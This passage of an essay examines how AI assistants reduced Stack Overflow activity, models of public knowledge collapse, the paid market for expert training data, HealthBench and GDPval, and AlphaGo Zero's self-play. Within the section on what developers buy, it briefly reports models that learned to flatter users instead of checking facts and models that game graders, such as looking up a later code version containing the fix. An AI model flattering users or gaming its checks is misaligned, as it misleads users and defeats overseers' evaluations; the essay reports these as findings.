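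ChatGPT took over good questions as well as bad ones. The share of posts with negative scores hardly changed, and repeats of earlier questions make up only about 3% of posts. The fall in activity depended more on the programming language. Python and JavaScript were among the languages that lost the most, and in general the fall was larger for languages with more projects on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. ChatGPT was trained partly on code from GitHub, so programmers apparently cut back most on asking people about the languages that were most common in its training data.

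### Which questions disappeared

Han and colleagues examined more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025, concentrating on Python. They had an AI model sort a sample of 54,600 by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The code that people posted with their questions also became more complex, which helps confirm the shift because it doesn't depend on the AI model's ratings.

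The researchers also compared topics by how much the site already contained on them. Topics that had been common before ChatGPT, such as loops and text searching, lost share, while rare ones, such as specialised database tools, gained it. The decline in easy questions occurred almost entirely within the common topics. There was no similar shift between 2019 and 2022, so this one probably wasn't just a continuation of an older trend.

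Neha Sharma and Simin Li also found that posts on existing topics fell by 13.4% after ChatGPT's release, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*. Seven months after the release, novel questions made up 40.9% of all posts, the highest share between 2020 and 2023. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025) concludes that ChatGPT raised the bar for what people ask on the site.

If only easy questions on familiar topics had disappeared, model developers would have lost little, because the archive already answers most of them. But these studies mainly report shares. In Han and colleagues' data, the share of advanced questions grew about 3.6 times. That would mean more advanced questions only if the total fell by less than

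$$1-\frac{1}{3.6} \approx 72\%$$

and the site's total fell by 78% in 2025 alone. Unless Python was very different from the rest of the site, programmers now post far fewer difficult questions than they did in 2022.

Easy questions also helped sustain the site. Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton that routine questions generate the traffic. Many experts also started by asking a simple question, then came back with harder ones and eventually answered other people's.

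### Who left

The evidence on who stopped contributing is less consistent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues divided posts by how many times the author had posted before. I have converted their estimates for the first six months into percentages:

| Author's earlier posts | Fall relative to the comparison sites |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 1 to 10 | 22% |
| 11 to 100 | 22% |
| More than 100 | 15% |

First-time posters held up best here, but the researchers cite another team that found a sharp fall among new users. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a similar result in a 2026 preprint by Junlei Du and colleagues, which covers seven Stack Exchange communities. In the communities where AI gives the best answers, newcomers became about half as likely to stay for a year, while the number of committed regulars hardly changed.

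Kenny Ching, of the University of Auckland, was more worried about experts. Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, InfrastructureNews reports. Less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users then left at an increasing rate, gradually closing the gap.

The teams disagree partly because they counted different things. A first post shows that someone arrived, whereas Du and colleagues measured whether people stayed. In the table, first posts held up while posts by people with one to ten earlier posts fell, as would happen if many newcomers asked one question and never returned.

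The findings about experts are harder to reconcile. Du found that regulars stayed in seven communities, while Ching found that they left Stack Overflow, where programmers had a particularly good alternative. The table also shows that Stack Overflow's most frequent posters posted less, and that their answers fell more than their questions. Losing answers harms training data more directly, because they contain most of the expertise.

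Ching's explanation is "signal compression": when anyone can use AI to produce an answer that looks expert, a good answer no longer shows that its author is an expert, so experts have less reason to write one. Some evidence from open-source software, where contributors propose changes to shared code and maintainers review them, supports this. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that reviewers no longer trust a fluent description to show that the contributor understood the change, and put more weight on evidence of testing and on how the contributor responds to feedback.

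Experts may also have stopped answering for simpler reasons. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that a smaller audience makes an answer less rewarding, and an expert who sees few interesting questions may just stop checking the site. A record of when people left can't show which reason mattered most.

### Model-like words in the answers that remain

The ban on AI answers should have made the remaining posts a good source of fresh expert data, but people can break the rule. In *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, Liu (2026) looked for signs of this in 3.8 million answers from 170 other Stack Exchange sites. Liu left out Stack Overflow because it would have dominated the results.

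Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "furthermore" and "ensure". By spring 2023, these words were about 14% more common than expected from the earlier trend. For comparison, Liu made 1,000 lists of ordinary words that had been about as common as the 56. Even the list that rose most increased by only about 7%.

The rise was concentrated on sites where people seldom edit answers. The words became about 29% more common relative to ordinary words on the least edited third of sites, but didn't change on the most edited third. The pattern also appeared among answers that nobody had edited, so it wasn't simply a result of editors deleting the words. It was linked mainly to how often authors revise their own answers. Perhaps people who polish their answers are less inclined to paste in text from a chatbot, but Liu couldn't observe who used one.

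These percentages don't measure the share of AI-written answers. Before ChatGPT, only 5.6% of answers contained any of the words, so a 14% rise adds less than one answer in a hundred. Many AI-written answers may contain none of the words, and some people may have started using them in their own writing. The results are more useful for choosing between sites. A developer would have more reason to trust recent answers from the heavily edited sites, though the evidence stops in March 2024.

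### How AI can reduce public knowledge while helping each user

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) offer a general explanation for declines like Stack Overflow's. Suppose an engineer tracks down a rare fault in a live system. The engineer's main reward is that the system works again. A clear public explanation would help many other programmers, but the engineer would gain little from writing it.

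Before chatbots, an engineer who needed help had to describe the problem to strangers, and getting an answer also produced a public explanation. If an AI tool answers the engineer privately, others never see the explanation. The engineer is better off today, but future engineers have less to learn from.

Acemoglu and colleagues turn this into a model of a community over many periods. Each person needs general knowledge, such as how a programming language works, as well as knowledge of their own case. Let $X$ be the precision of the community's general knowledge and $Y$ the precision of one person's knowledge of their case. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so higher is better.) In the simplest version, a person who puts in effort $e$ expects to gain

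$$U = P(X)\,P(Y) - \frac{e^{\alpha}}{\alpha}, \qquad Y = Y_0 + ae + \tau$$

The function $P(z) = 2\Phi(\sqrt z)-1$ is the chance of being close enough to the truth, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. $Y_0$ is what the person already knows about their case, $a$ is how much they learn per unit of effort, and $\tau$ is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The last term of $U$ is the burden of effort, and $\alpha$, which is greater than 1, sets how quickly that burden rises.

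The two chances multiply because both kinds of knowledge are necessary. Details of a crash don't help someone who doesn't understand the language. Effort is therefore more worthwhile when general knowledge is greater, and less worthwhile when AI advice is better. If AI raises $Y$ from 1 to 4, the chance of getting the case right rises from 68% to 95%. But the gain from a little more effort, which depends on the slope of $P$, falls by 89%.

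General knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + bE_t} + \Sigma^2$$

where $E_t$ is everyone's effort combined and $b$ is how much of it reaches the public. $\Sigma^2$ measures how much the world changes in each period, for example through new versions of a library. Each person's contribution to $E_t$ is tiny, so nobody takes it into account when deciding how hard to work.

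### When general knowledge collapses

For $X$ to stay constant, the public contribution has to make up for what change erodes. Rearranging the last equation gives the amount needed:

$$bE = \frac{\Sigma^2X^2}{1-\Sigma^2X}$$

When $X$ is small, this is roughly proportional to $X^2$. Effort also falls as $X$ falls, because general knowledge makes effort worthwhile. How fast effort falls depends on its elasticity, $\varepsilon = 1/(\alpha-1)$, which is roughly the percentage drop in effort when its return drops by 1%. For small $X$, effort is proportional to $X^{\varepsilon/2}$.

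A small stock of knowledge dwindles to nothing if the elasticity is above 4, because effort shrinks faster than the amount needed, but recovers if the elasticity is below 4. At an elasticity of 4, which is high, a 10% drop in the return would cut effort by about a third.

A simplified calculation shows the difference. Choose units in which $\Sigma^2$ and $b$ are 1, so that $X$ can't exceed 1, and suppose that the public contribution is exactly $sX^{\varepsilon/2}$, where $s$ falls as AI makes effort less rewarding. With an elasticity of 6, the stock is steady when

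$$sX(1-X) = 1$$

Since $X(1-X)$ is never more than ¼, there is no solution once $s$ drops below 4. With an elasticity of 2, the steady stock is $s/(1+s)$, which is always above zero. If both communities start with a stock of 0.8, these are the long-run results:

| Fall in the return to effort | Stock with elasticity 2 | Stock with elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
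| 10% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 |

The last column shows the two conditions for collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues derive. Effort must be elastic enough, and the AI must be accurate enough to push the return on effort below a threshold. Just before the threshold, the community still has most of its knowledge, so a modest improvement in the AI can have a very large effect. Collapse also depends on how much knowledge the community starts with. After a 5% fall in the return, a community with an elasticity of 6 would still collapse if its stock of knowledge started below about 0.32.

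Even without collapse in this strict sense, the stock could become very small. With an elasticity of 2, the 89% fall in the earlier example would leave it at about 0.05.

More accurate AI therefore helps people at first and may later harm them. Better sharing of what people learn (a larger $b$) always helps. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that a regulator could in principle prevent collapse by adding noise to the AI's recommendations. If knowledge has already fallen too low, the regulator would first withhold the recommendations until people had rebuilt their knowledge.

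### People who would contribute anyway

In the model, everyone is the same and works only to get answers for their own use. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that this leaves out older people whose main activity is passing on knowledge. Robbins borrows the idea from anthropologists who argue that grandmothers shaped human evolution by helping to provide for the young. An older expert still has a reason to teach even when AI can give a beginner a quick answer.

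Even a small group like this would greatly change the model's result. In the simplified example, keeping the stock at 0.8 takes a public contribution of 3.2 per period. If a few people always contributed a total of 0.1 per period, about 3% of that, and everyone else stopped, the stock would settle at about 0.27 instead of zero. Acemoglu and colleagues show that a steady outside supply of knowledge removes the zero outcome, though the supply in their example is AI-generated data.

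Stack Overflow's most experienced contributors look like the grandmothers in this argument, since many answered far more questions than they asked. But they cut back too, and Ching found them leaving at an increasing rate. Their contributions evidently depended on something AI changed, perhaps recognition, an audience or interesting questions. They will also need successors, who will be harder to find if fewer newcomers stay.

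Robbins wants institutions to create jobs for senior practitioners who would check AI output and use the errors they find to improve standards and training data. The work wouldn't rely on volunteers, but somebody would have to pay for it.

### How much the model explains

Kallel and El Louadi's July 2026 appraisal has the same main title as Lovett's paper, *The Tragedy of the Cognitive Commons*. They argue that the model describes a real risk but doesn't show that collapse is likely. Their most important objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity. It can't be calculated from the 25% fall in Stack Overflow posts, because posts aren't the same as effort and nobody knows how much the return fell.

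The elasticity probably varies a lot between professions. Doctors and lawyers have licences, legal liability and reputations to protect, so they can't stop learning when a machine gives good answers. Posting on Stack Overflow was voluntary, so it may be close to the worst case. A similar collapse in radiology reports would be surprising.

Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI can add to general knowledge. AlphaFold, for example, predicted protein structures that researchers everywhere can use. A chatbot could help a programmer turn a one-off fix into clear documentation, so that more of each person's effort reaches the public. They also doubt the proposed remedy, because no company has a reason to make its own product worse.

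Their point about where the knowledge has gone applies especially to programming. People still have problems and reason about them, but much of this now happens in private chats. We can't tell from the site's figures whether knowledge is no longer being produced or has moved out of public view. Other programmers lose access either way, but a company that trains on its own users' chats may still have access to knowledge that has moved there.

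### Coding models improved anyway

The strongest evidence against a shortage of training data is that coding models kept improving as fewer people posted on Stack Overflow. OpenAI's base models, for example, kept getting better at predicting the company's own code, and they improved faster in 2026. The share of developers using AI tools also rose, from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to surveys described in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

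This is evidence against the idea that a smaller public record will soon make AI advice worse. Kallel and El Louadi treat that idea as the theory's most testable prediction, and say it fails if advice doesn't deteriorate over a long enough period. So far, the prediction has failed for programming in general. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also warned that less public data would limit future models, but there is little sign of that yet.

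But the improvement doesn't contradict the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which treats the AI's accuracy as a fixed number, independent of the stock of public knowledge. In their model, a more accurate AI makes people contribute less, and people's general knowledge declines. The quality of a coding assistant doesn't measure that knowledge.

One reason for the improvement is that the old posts still exist. By June 2023 the archive held 58 million questions and answers, and developers can include them in every new training set. A senior Stack Overflow executive says in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) that predictions of the site's demise confuse a change in how people get knowledge with the loss of that knowledge. That is fair for problems that programmers had solved by 2022. The company also sells licences to its data, but buyers mostly get old answers because the site receives about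 1,000 new questions a month.

Programming also offers unusually good substitutes for new Stack Overflow answers. AI developers can run a model's code against tests and reward the code that passes. They can also pay programmers to write solutions. Public code on GitHub shows finished work, and documentation explains how a library should behave. Chats with coding assistants show which problems people have.

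### Whether the substitutes cover new libraries

A library released last month is the hardest case for a model trained on the old archive, which contains nothing about it. Programmers at first used Stack Overflow to discuss new AI tools. Han and colleagues found that the tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total. But at that share, only about six of the 3,862 questions asked in December 2025 would be about the interface. A model can no longer learn much from the site about a new tool, even one that many people use.

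Suppose a programmer gets an error from a new library. An assistant can read the library's documentation and source code, try a repair and run the programmer's tests. If the tests reproduce the error, this may work even if no one has solved the problem before. When the documentation and tests are good, this may be better than asking on Stack Overflow, where the programmer might have waited days for an answer.

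Assistants are weaker when the fault isn't in the documentation and is hard to reproduce. For example, a library might lose data only when thousands of people use it at once, or only in combination with another company's database. The tests pass, so the assistant has no sign that anything is wrong. On Stack Overflow, somebody who had seen the same fault could have explained it, and others could have confirmed or corrected the explanation. Such faults are like uncommon diseases, and very few users of a small library may ever see them.

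A private chat can record such a discovery, but often unclearly. If the programmer stops replying after the third suggestion, it may have worked or the programmer may have given up. The chat also has no competing answers or votes. The record stays with the company that runs the assistant. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this favours whichever company attracts users first, since its rivals can't learn from those conversations. A company with many users might learn about a new library's faults within days, while the developer of an open model sees only the documentation.

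Public code review preserves some human judgement, because maintainers discuss what is wrong with a proposed change. But in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, 57% of the classifiable responses about unequal effort described reviewers who explained and mentored in proportion to the effort they saw. If reviewers suspect that a contributor just pasted in an AI's work, they may reject it with little comment, leaving less material for training later models.

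None of these studies measured how well models handle libraries released after public discussion dwindled. A useful test would compare a model's answers about those libraries with its answers about older, equally well-documented ones. It would need to include faults discovered only through use, and programmers who had already solved those faults would need to judge the answers.

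## Hiring experts to produce new training data

Programmers answered one another's questions on Stack Overflow for free, and most of them have stopped. AI developers can instead pay people to write new material. Unlike relying on volunteers, this lets the developer choose the subject, check the author's qualifications and keep the result from competitors.

### The trade in late 2026

Several companies recruit professionals and sell their work to AI developers. One of the largest is Mercor, which began in 2023 with hiring software. Its chief executive announced in November that it had raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Competitors include Surge AI, Handshake, Turing and Scale AI, which long supplied OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Reuters reported that Surge considered raising $1 billion in 2025 at a $15 billion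 valuation (cited in *Feeding the machine*). Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*).

Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to a report by The Information cited in 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that develop general-purpose models. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and researchers.

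Foody says that more than five million experts in Mercor's network are "getting paid" to train models. Two-thirds of the half-year's revenue is about $410 million, which averages about $80 per expert, so most must have done little or no paid work. At $90 an hour, the same money would employ about 4,400 people full-time for those six months.

The news site ForkLog reports that about 20% of contractors at Labelbox, another supplier, earned more than $90 an hour, and nearly 10% earned more than $120. It also reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and practice environments in 2025, rising to $8 billion by 2030.

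The business may not be stable. Mercor lost its work for Meta because of a security breach, according to *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026). The Information argues that these suppliers have no lasting advantage over new competitors, and notes that some AI developers have tried many suppliers. Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as companies that want to test and adapt AI for their own work make up more of its customers. It is also seeking Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

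### What developers buy

The simplest product is a worked demonstration, which the developer uses for imitation training as it would a radiologist's report. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry around the start of 2026, explain that one good solution is enough for this. Imitation training therefore suits tasks that an expert can do well but a program can't easily grade.

Experts also compare answers. They read two responses to the same question and choose the better one. Developers commonly use these choices to train a second model, called a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score $r$. They adjust the scores so that this formula predicts the experts' choices as well as possible:

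$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, experts should prefer A about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score well. One weakness is that choosing between answers doesn't record the expert's reasons. *Feeding the machine* describes models that learned to compliment the user instead of checking facts, and says that even when specialists judge the answers, the result often only sounds more expert.

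A scoring guide, or *rubric*, records more of the expert's reasons. The expert lists what a good answer should contain and what it must avoid, and assigns points to each item. Another model can then use the rubric to score any number of new answers.

Developers also buy realistic tasks, each with an instruction and an automatic grader. Many of the tasks run inside a copy of real software, such as a spreadsheet program. Training reinforces the model's higher-scoring attempts. Barber and Denain report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned figures of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five.

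Good tasks are hard to design because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of attempts. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of including at least one success. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Developers therefore use up their tasks as their models improve and have to replace them with harder ones. Developers also have to check the graders repeatedly, because models find ways to score well without doing the work. In a programming task, a model might look up a later version of the code that contains the fix.

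Finally, companies have records of their employees' ordinary work, including corrected drafts and approved decisions. These show how the company does things, which no outside expert knows. Catrinescu suspects that most firms waste this material, since every AI system encountered during the paper's research discarded corrections by default. Recent records, like edited X-ray reports, may also be influenced by models.

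### The professionals behind HealthBench and GDPval

OpenAI published two projects in 2025 that show how much expert labour this work can take. Both are evaluations, which measure what a model can do. Training a model on them would spoil them as tests, but developers can pay experts to produce similar material for training.

HealthBench tests answers to health questions. *Dissecting HealthBench* (Liu and Liu, 2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries wrote 48,562 scoring criteria for 5,000 conversations, or about 185 criteria per physician. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives examples: an answer gains 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score is the net points divided by the maximum available, so an answer that earns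 12 of 20 points but loses 8 for a mistake scores 20%.

A language model, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. Agnoli and colleagues tested it on 3,000 examples that physicians had graded. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another. The researchers then used it to grade nearly 3,500 of the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, which earned 38.2% of the available points. The researchers' own coders had no clinical expertise, so the grades depended on judgments that the physicians had written down by 2025.

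If medical guidance changes, however, the rubrics will keep rewarding the old advice until a physician revises them. Rare conditions are also thinly covered. Liu and Liu found 57 rare diseases mentioned 176 times in total, or about three times each. Most of the conversations are synthetic, so the physicians mainly contributed the standard for judging answers.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tests office work with 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations. Contributors needed at least four years' experience and averaged 14. Applicants had to pass a video interview, background check, training course and quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one in ten. Each occupation had at least five experts, which implies at least 220 contributors and more than 2,200 applicants.

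The contributors based their tasks on real work and supplied a finished product for each, such as a legal document or a spreadsheet. A typical task would take a professional about seven hours. Experts reviewed each task five times on average to check that it was realistic and that someone else in the occupation could do it.

Judging each model also took roughly a working year of expert time. For 220 of the tasks, professionals compared the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. OpenAI collected nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 for each model, and each comparison took over an hour.

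Patwardhan and colleagues also built an automatic grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. The grader agreed less with experts about OpenAI's stronger models, the kind a developer most needs to judge well. It was based on GPT-5, and models often favour their own responses. The experts also agreed less with each other about stronger models, whose work was harder to distinguish from a person's.

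### When hired experts use AI

A developer who pays for expert work may receive a language model's output instead. In 2023 Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and an automatic text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues found that asking people not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut use by about half.

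Those figures may not apply to a doctor earning $120 an hour in 2026, but most professionals now have access to a capable model. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed software developers at Microsoft in August. Of the 331 whose answers they analysed, 89% said that AI helped them "a lot" or "quite a bit" in their daily work. This suggests that a programmer hired to work unaided would have to give up an everyday habit, though the survey didn't measure cheating by paid contributors. A researcher at a newer AI company told Barber and Denain that making sure contractors are "not just using LLMs" was part of the "grunt work" of managing them.

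Interviews and background checks can confirm who the contributors are, but not how they work. The time they spend on a task gives a little more evidence of that. Experts took an average of 109 minutes to grade a model's work on a GDPval task for the first time, so a verdict after two minutes would look suspicious. A developer can also have a second expert solve the task without seeing the first solution. This can expose errors that the first expert copied from a model, unless the second expert asked the same model. None of these checks reliably detects an expert who reads a model's answer and rewrites it.

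Sometimes the company that hires the experts exposes their work to a model's influence. OpenAI, for example, used its own models to screen GDPval submissions and flag possible errors, although it told the experts to treat the comments as suggestions.

When hired experts use AI, the harm depends on what the developer is buying. If good tests confirm that a piece of code works, it hardly matters who wrote it. AI help is more damaging when experts compare answers or write rubrics, because the developer is paying for their independent judgment. An expert who consults a model about that model's own answer may miss the same mistake the model missed.

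### Who pays for an expert's training

Developers who hire carefully can get unaided work from people who can still do it, but someone has to train those people first. GDPval's contributors had an average of 14 years' experience in ordinary jobs. A developer who wants equally experienced people in 2040 will depend largely on the people employers hire now.

Catrinescu estimates that becoming a senior professional costs €433,000, of which workers bear 93%. The total includes tuition, pay lost while studying and an assumed five hours a week of voluntary learning over 20 years. The figure is rough, but it shows how little of an expert's training a company pays for when it hires one for a few weeks.

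A version of Catrinescu's paper revised in October 2026 models what happens to a firm's supply of experts when its staff use AI. The firm has two groups of employees, juniors and seniors. A worker's skill $S$, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,\big[(1-u)-S\big]$$

where $u$ is the extent to which the worker relies on AI and $\kappa$ is the speed of learning and forgetting, set at 0.2 per year. Skill moves towards $1-u$. Catrinescu assumes that new recruits start at 0.2 and become senior at 0.9. For one worker whose reliance on AI stays constant, the equation gives these results:

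| Reliance on AI | Long-run skill | Years to become senior |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 10.4 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 13.5 |
| 10% | 0.90 | never |
| 50% | 0.50 | never |

In the model, juniors do the documented, routine tasks and seniors do the tasks that depend on experience. AI gradually takes over more of what seniors do and makes it manageable for juniors. Practice on tasks that AI handles well doesn't produce a senior, so the formation of new seniors depends on the number of juniors, how much they work unaided and how many tasks AI doesn't yet cover. In the main scenario for 2035, relative to 2022, these are

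$$0.96 \times 0.43 \times 0.87 \approx 0.36$$

The firm then produces new seniors at about a third of the old rate, mostly because juniors rely on AI. It runs short of seniors in 2032 and leaves 1.5% of its work undone by 2035 and 9% by 2050. In 2035 its wage bill is 21% below the 2022 level, so a manager who plans three years ahead has little reason to change course. The firm could give juniors a fifth of the uncovered work to do unaided. That would raise the production of new seniors from 0.36 to 0.59 of the old rate, but the juniors' poorer work would lower annual output by about 4%.

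These results depend on the assumption that only unaided practice builds expertise. Catrinescu acknowledges that juniors might also learn by using AI and dealing with the consequences of its mistakes, but leaves the question open. The dates are only illustrations because they depend on an assumed rate at which AI takes over seniors' tasks. In the equations, outside AI suppliers also cover more tasks at the same underlying rate however few experts remain. The model therefore describes a firm running short of experts, but doesn't include a calculation of whether AI would get worse as a result.

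Some evidence suggests that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. Catrinescu cites an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school students. Unrestricted access to a model improved the students' practice work by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam without it. A version that withheld solutions and prompted students to do their own work improved practice by 127% and did not lower exam scores. In one small study, trainee endoscopists who had learned with AI also did better without it.

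Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed Microsoft developers, some of whom said they had learned new skills with AI. Others had written down knowledge they used to keep in their heads, because AI agents needed instructions and standards. These written records could turn private expertise into new training material. But the findings are self-reported, and only 8.9% of those invited responded. Choudhuri and colleagues also warn that some developers could become "hollow orchestrators", who approve work they can no longer judge.

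### Evidence on entry-level hiring

Employment of young workers has lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI. Catrinescu cites US payroll data from Brynjolfsson and colleagues showing that, by June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in these occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The gap was 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. On the job site Indeed, US entry-level advertisements fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior ones rose by 14.7%.

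Other evidence is less worrying. The OECD found that the role of language models in young people's difficulties in the job market "appears to be limited", and the European Central Bank attributes the weakness in the euro area to a slower economy. In the United States, employers surveyed in the autumn planned to hire 2.4% fewer graduates from the class of 2026, but by spring they planned to hire 5.6% more. IBM announced that it would triple its US entry-level hiring in 2026, partly to secure its future supply of senior staff.

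I think the payroll data are the best evidence that AI has reduced entry-level work, because a general slowdown can't easily explain why young people did worse in some occupations than in others. The data can't rule out other problems in those occupations, and they don't show a collapse in hiring across the economy. IBM's plan shows that an employer can see a reason to keep training people.

Hiring figures also don't show what new employees practise. IBM is moving its entry-level jobs away from coding and towards work with customers. Its recruits could have good careers without learning to find obscure bugs, the kind of skill that a developer of coding models would later want to buy.

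### Whether a few experts are enough

Developers may not need many experts. A modern model has already learned much from public text, so experts have to supply only what it lacks. The rubrics physicians wrote for HealthBench can be used to grade any number of later answers, and a model can attempt the same training task hundreds of times. Foody says a company can start with a capable open model and adapt it with "a fraction of the resources" needed at the frontier, although he doesn't say how many experts this takes.

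Experts don't seem to be scarce yet, either. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding them "isn't that hard", and that the difficult part is managing them and checking their work. If AI developers need only a few hundred people from each profession, they could probably outbid other employers even as the profession shrinks.

This argument is strongest for work that an expert can fully describe. GDPval left out tasks that involve a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or communication with other people. Public tests also cover a small part of the economy. In Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test questions. Among healthcare practitioners, only 12 of 89 occupations do. Mercor sells evaluations, so it has an interest in finding gaps, and developers' private data may cover more. Still, hiring a few experts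 per occupation would mean hiring thousands of people, many in fields where nobody has yet written the tasks.

A small group also can't replace a large profession's experience of rare events. Suppose one programmer in 10,000 encounters a particular fault each year. A panel of five would almost certainly never see it, and the model's developer wouldn't know to ask about it. A programmer who did encounter it could post about it on Stack Overflow without being asked.

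OpenAI could choose fewer than one in ten applicants for GDPval because many experienced people had applied. If that supply ran down and 220 experts were enough, a developer could afford to train replacements. At Catrinescu's estimate of €433,000 each, training 220 would cost about €95 million. Training 2,200 and choosing the best tenth would cost about €950 million, far less than the $8 billion that OpenAI reportedly plans to spend on experts and practice environments by 2030. But the training would take about ten years, and the trainees would need real patients or clients and senior colleagues to correct them, so a developer would have to start while experts were still easy to hire.

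## Go and formal mathematics: checking answers without an expert

New experts take about ten years to train, so a developer who runs short of them would like to train models without them. The best evidence that this can work comes from the board game Go. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a champion program that started by imitating human players, and then a stronger one that learned without any human games.

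### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

According to *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), the original AlphaGo learned from thousands of games played by human amateurs and professionals. One neural network learned to predict the human player's next move and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to predict who would win. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

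Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with a random network and the rules of the game. Its training was a loop:

1. In each position, the network gives every legal move $a$ a probability $p_a$ and estimates the likely winner with a number $v$ between −1 and 1.
2. The program uses these numbers to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The share of the exploration that it spends on each move, $\pi_a$, is usually a better guide to the best move than $p_a$.
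3. The program picks a move using these shares and continues until the game ends. The rules then determine the result $z$, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to bring $p$ closer to $\pi$ and $v$ closer to $z$.

Leaving out a small term that discourages extreme settings, the training penalty for one position is

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi_a\log p_a$$

The second part is the same logarithmic penalty that a model receives for failing to predict a radiologist's words. AlphaGo Zero still learns by imitation, but it imitates the result of its own search instead of a person's choice.

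After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

These scores exaggerate the benefit of training without human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design than the version that beat Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training a network of the same design to predict human moves. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. Self-play therefore worked better than imitation alone, but starting from human games can also work. AlphaGo Master learned from them first, then trained by self-play, and became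 far stronger than any person.

### Why self-play doesn't cause collapse

AlphaGo Zero trained only on positions from its latest 500,000 games. That is close to replacement, the arrangement that ruined language models in earlier experiments, and AlphaGo Zero had no original human data to prevent the same decline. It kept improving because the rules of Go supplied information that the previous network didn't have.

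As a simplified example, suppose a program plays move A in 90% of games and move B in 10%, and wins 40% of the games with A and 60% of those with B. A new model that imitates all these games learns the same 90–10 split, apart from sampling error. Now suppose it imitates only the games that the program won. Out of 100 games, these are 36 with A and 6 with B, so B's share rises to 14%. Each round of this multiplies the odds of B by 1.5. B becomes the more common choice after six rounds and reaches 86% after ten, although no person recommended it.

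Game results have a similar effect in AlphaGo Zero, though it uses them less directly, through its estimates of who is winning. The search also adds information, because the program applies the rules to work out the position each move leads to. The larger network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without searching and 5,185 when it searched. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

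None of this helps with a move the program never plays. If B's share in the example had started at zero, it would have stayed there. Silver and colleagues therefore added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that any legal move might be tried, and varied the first 30 moves of every game. In the loops that produced text at a low temperature, the models instead favoured what was already common.

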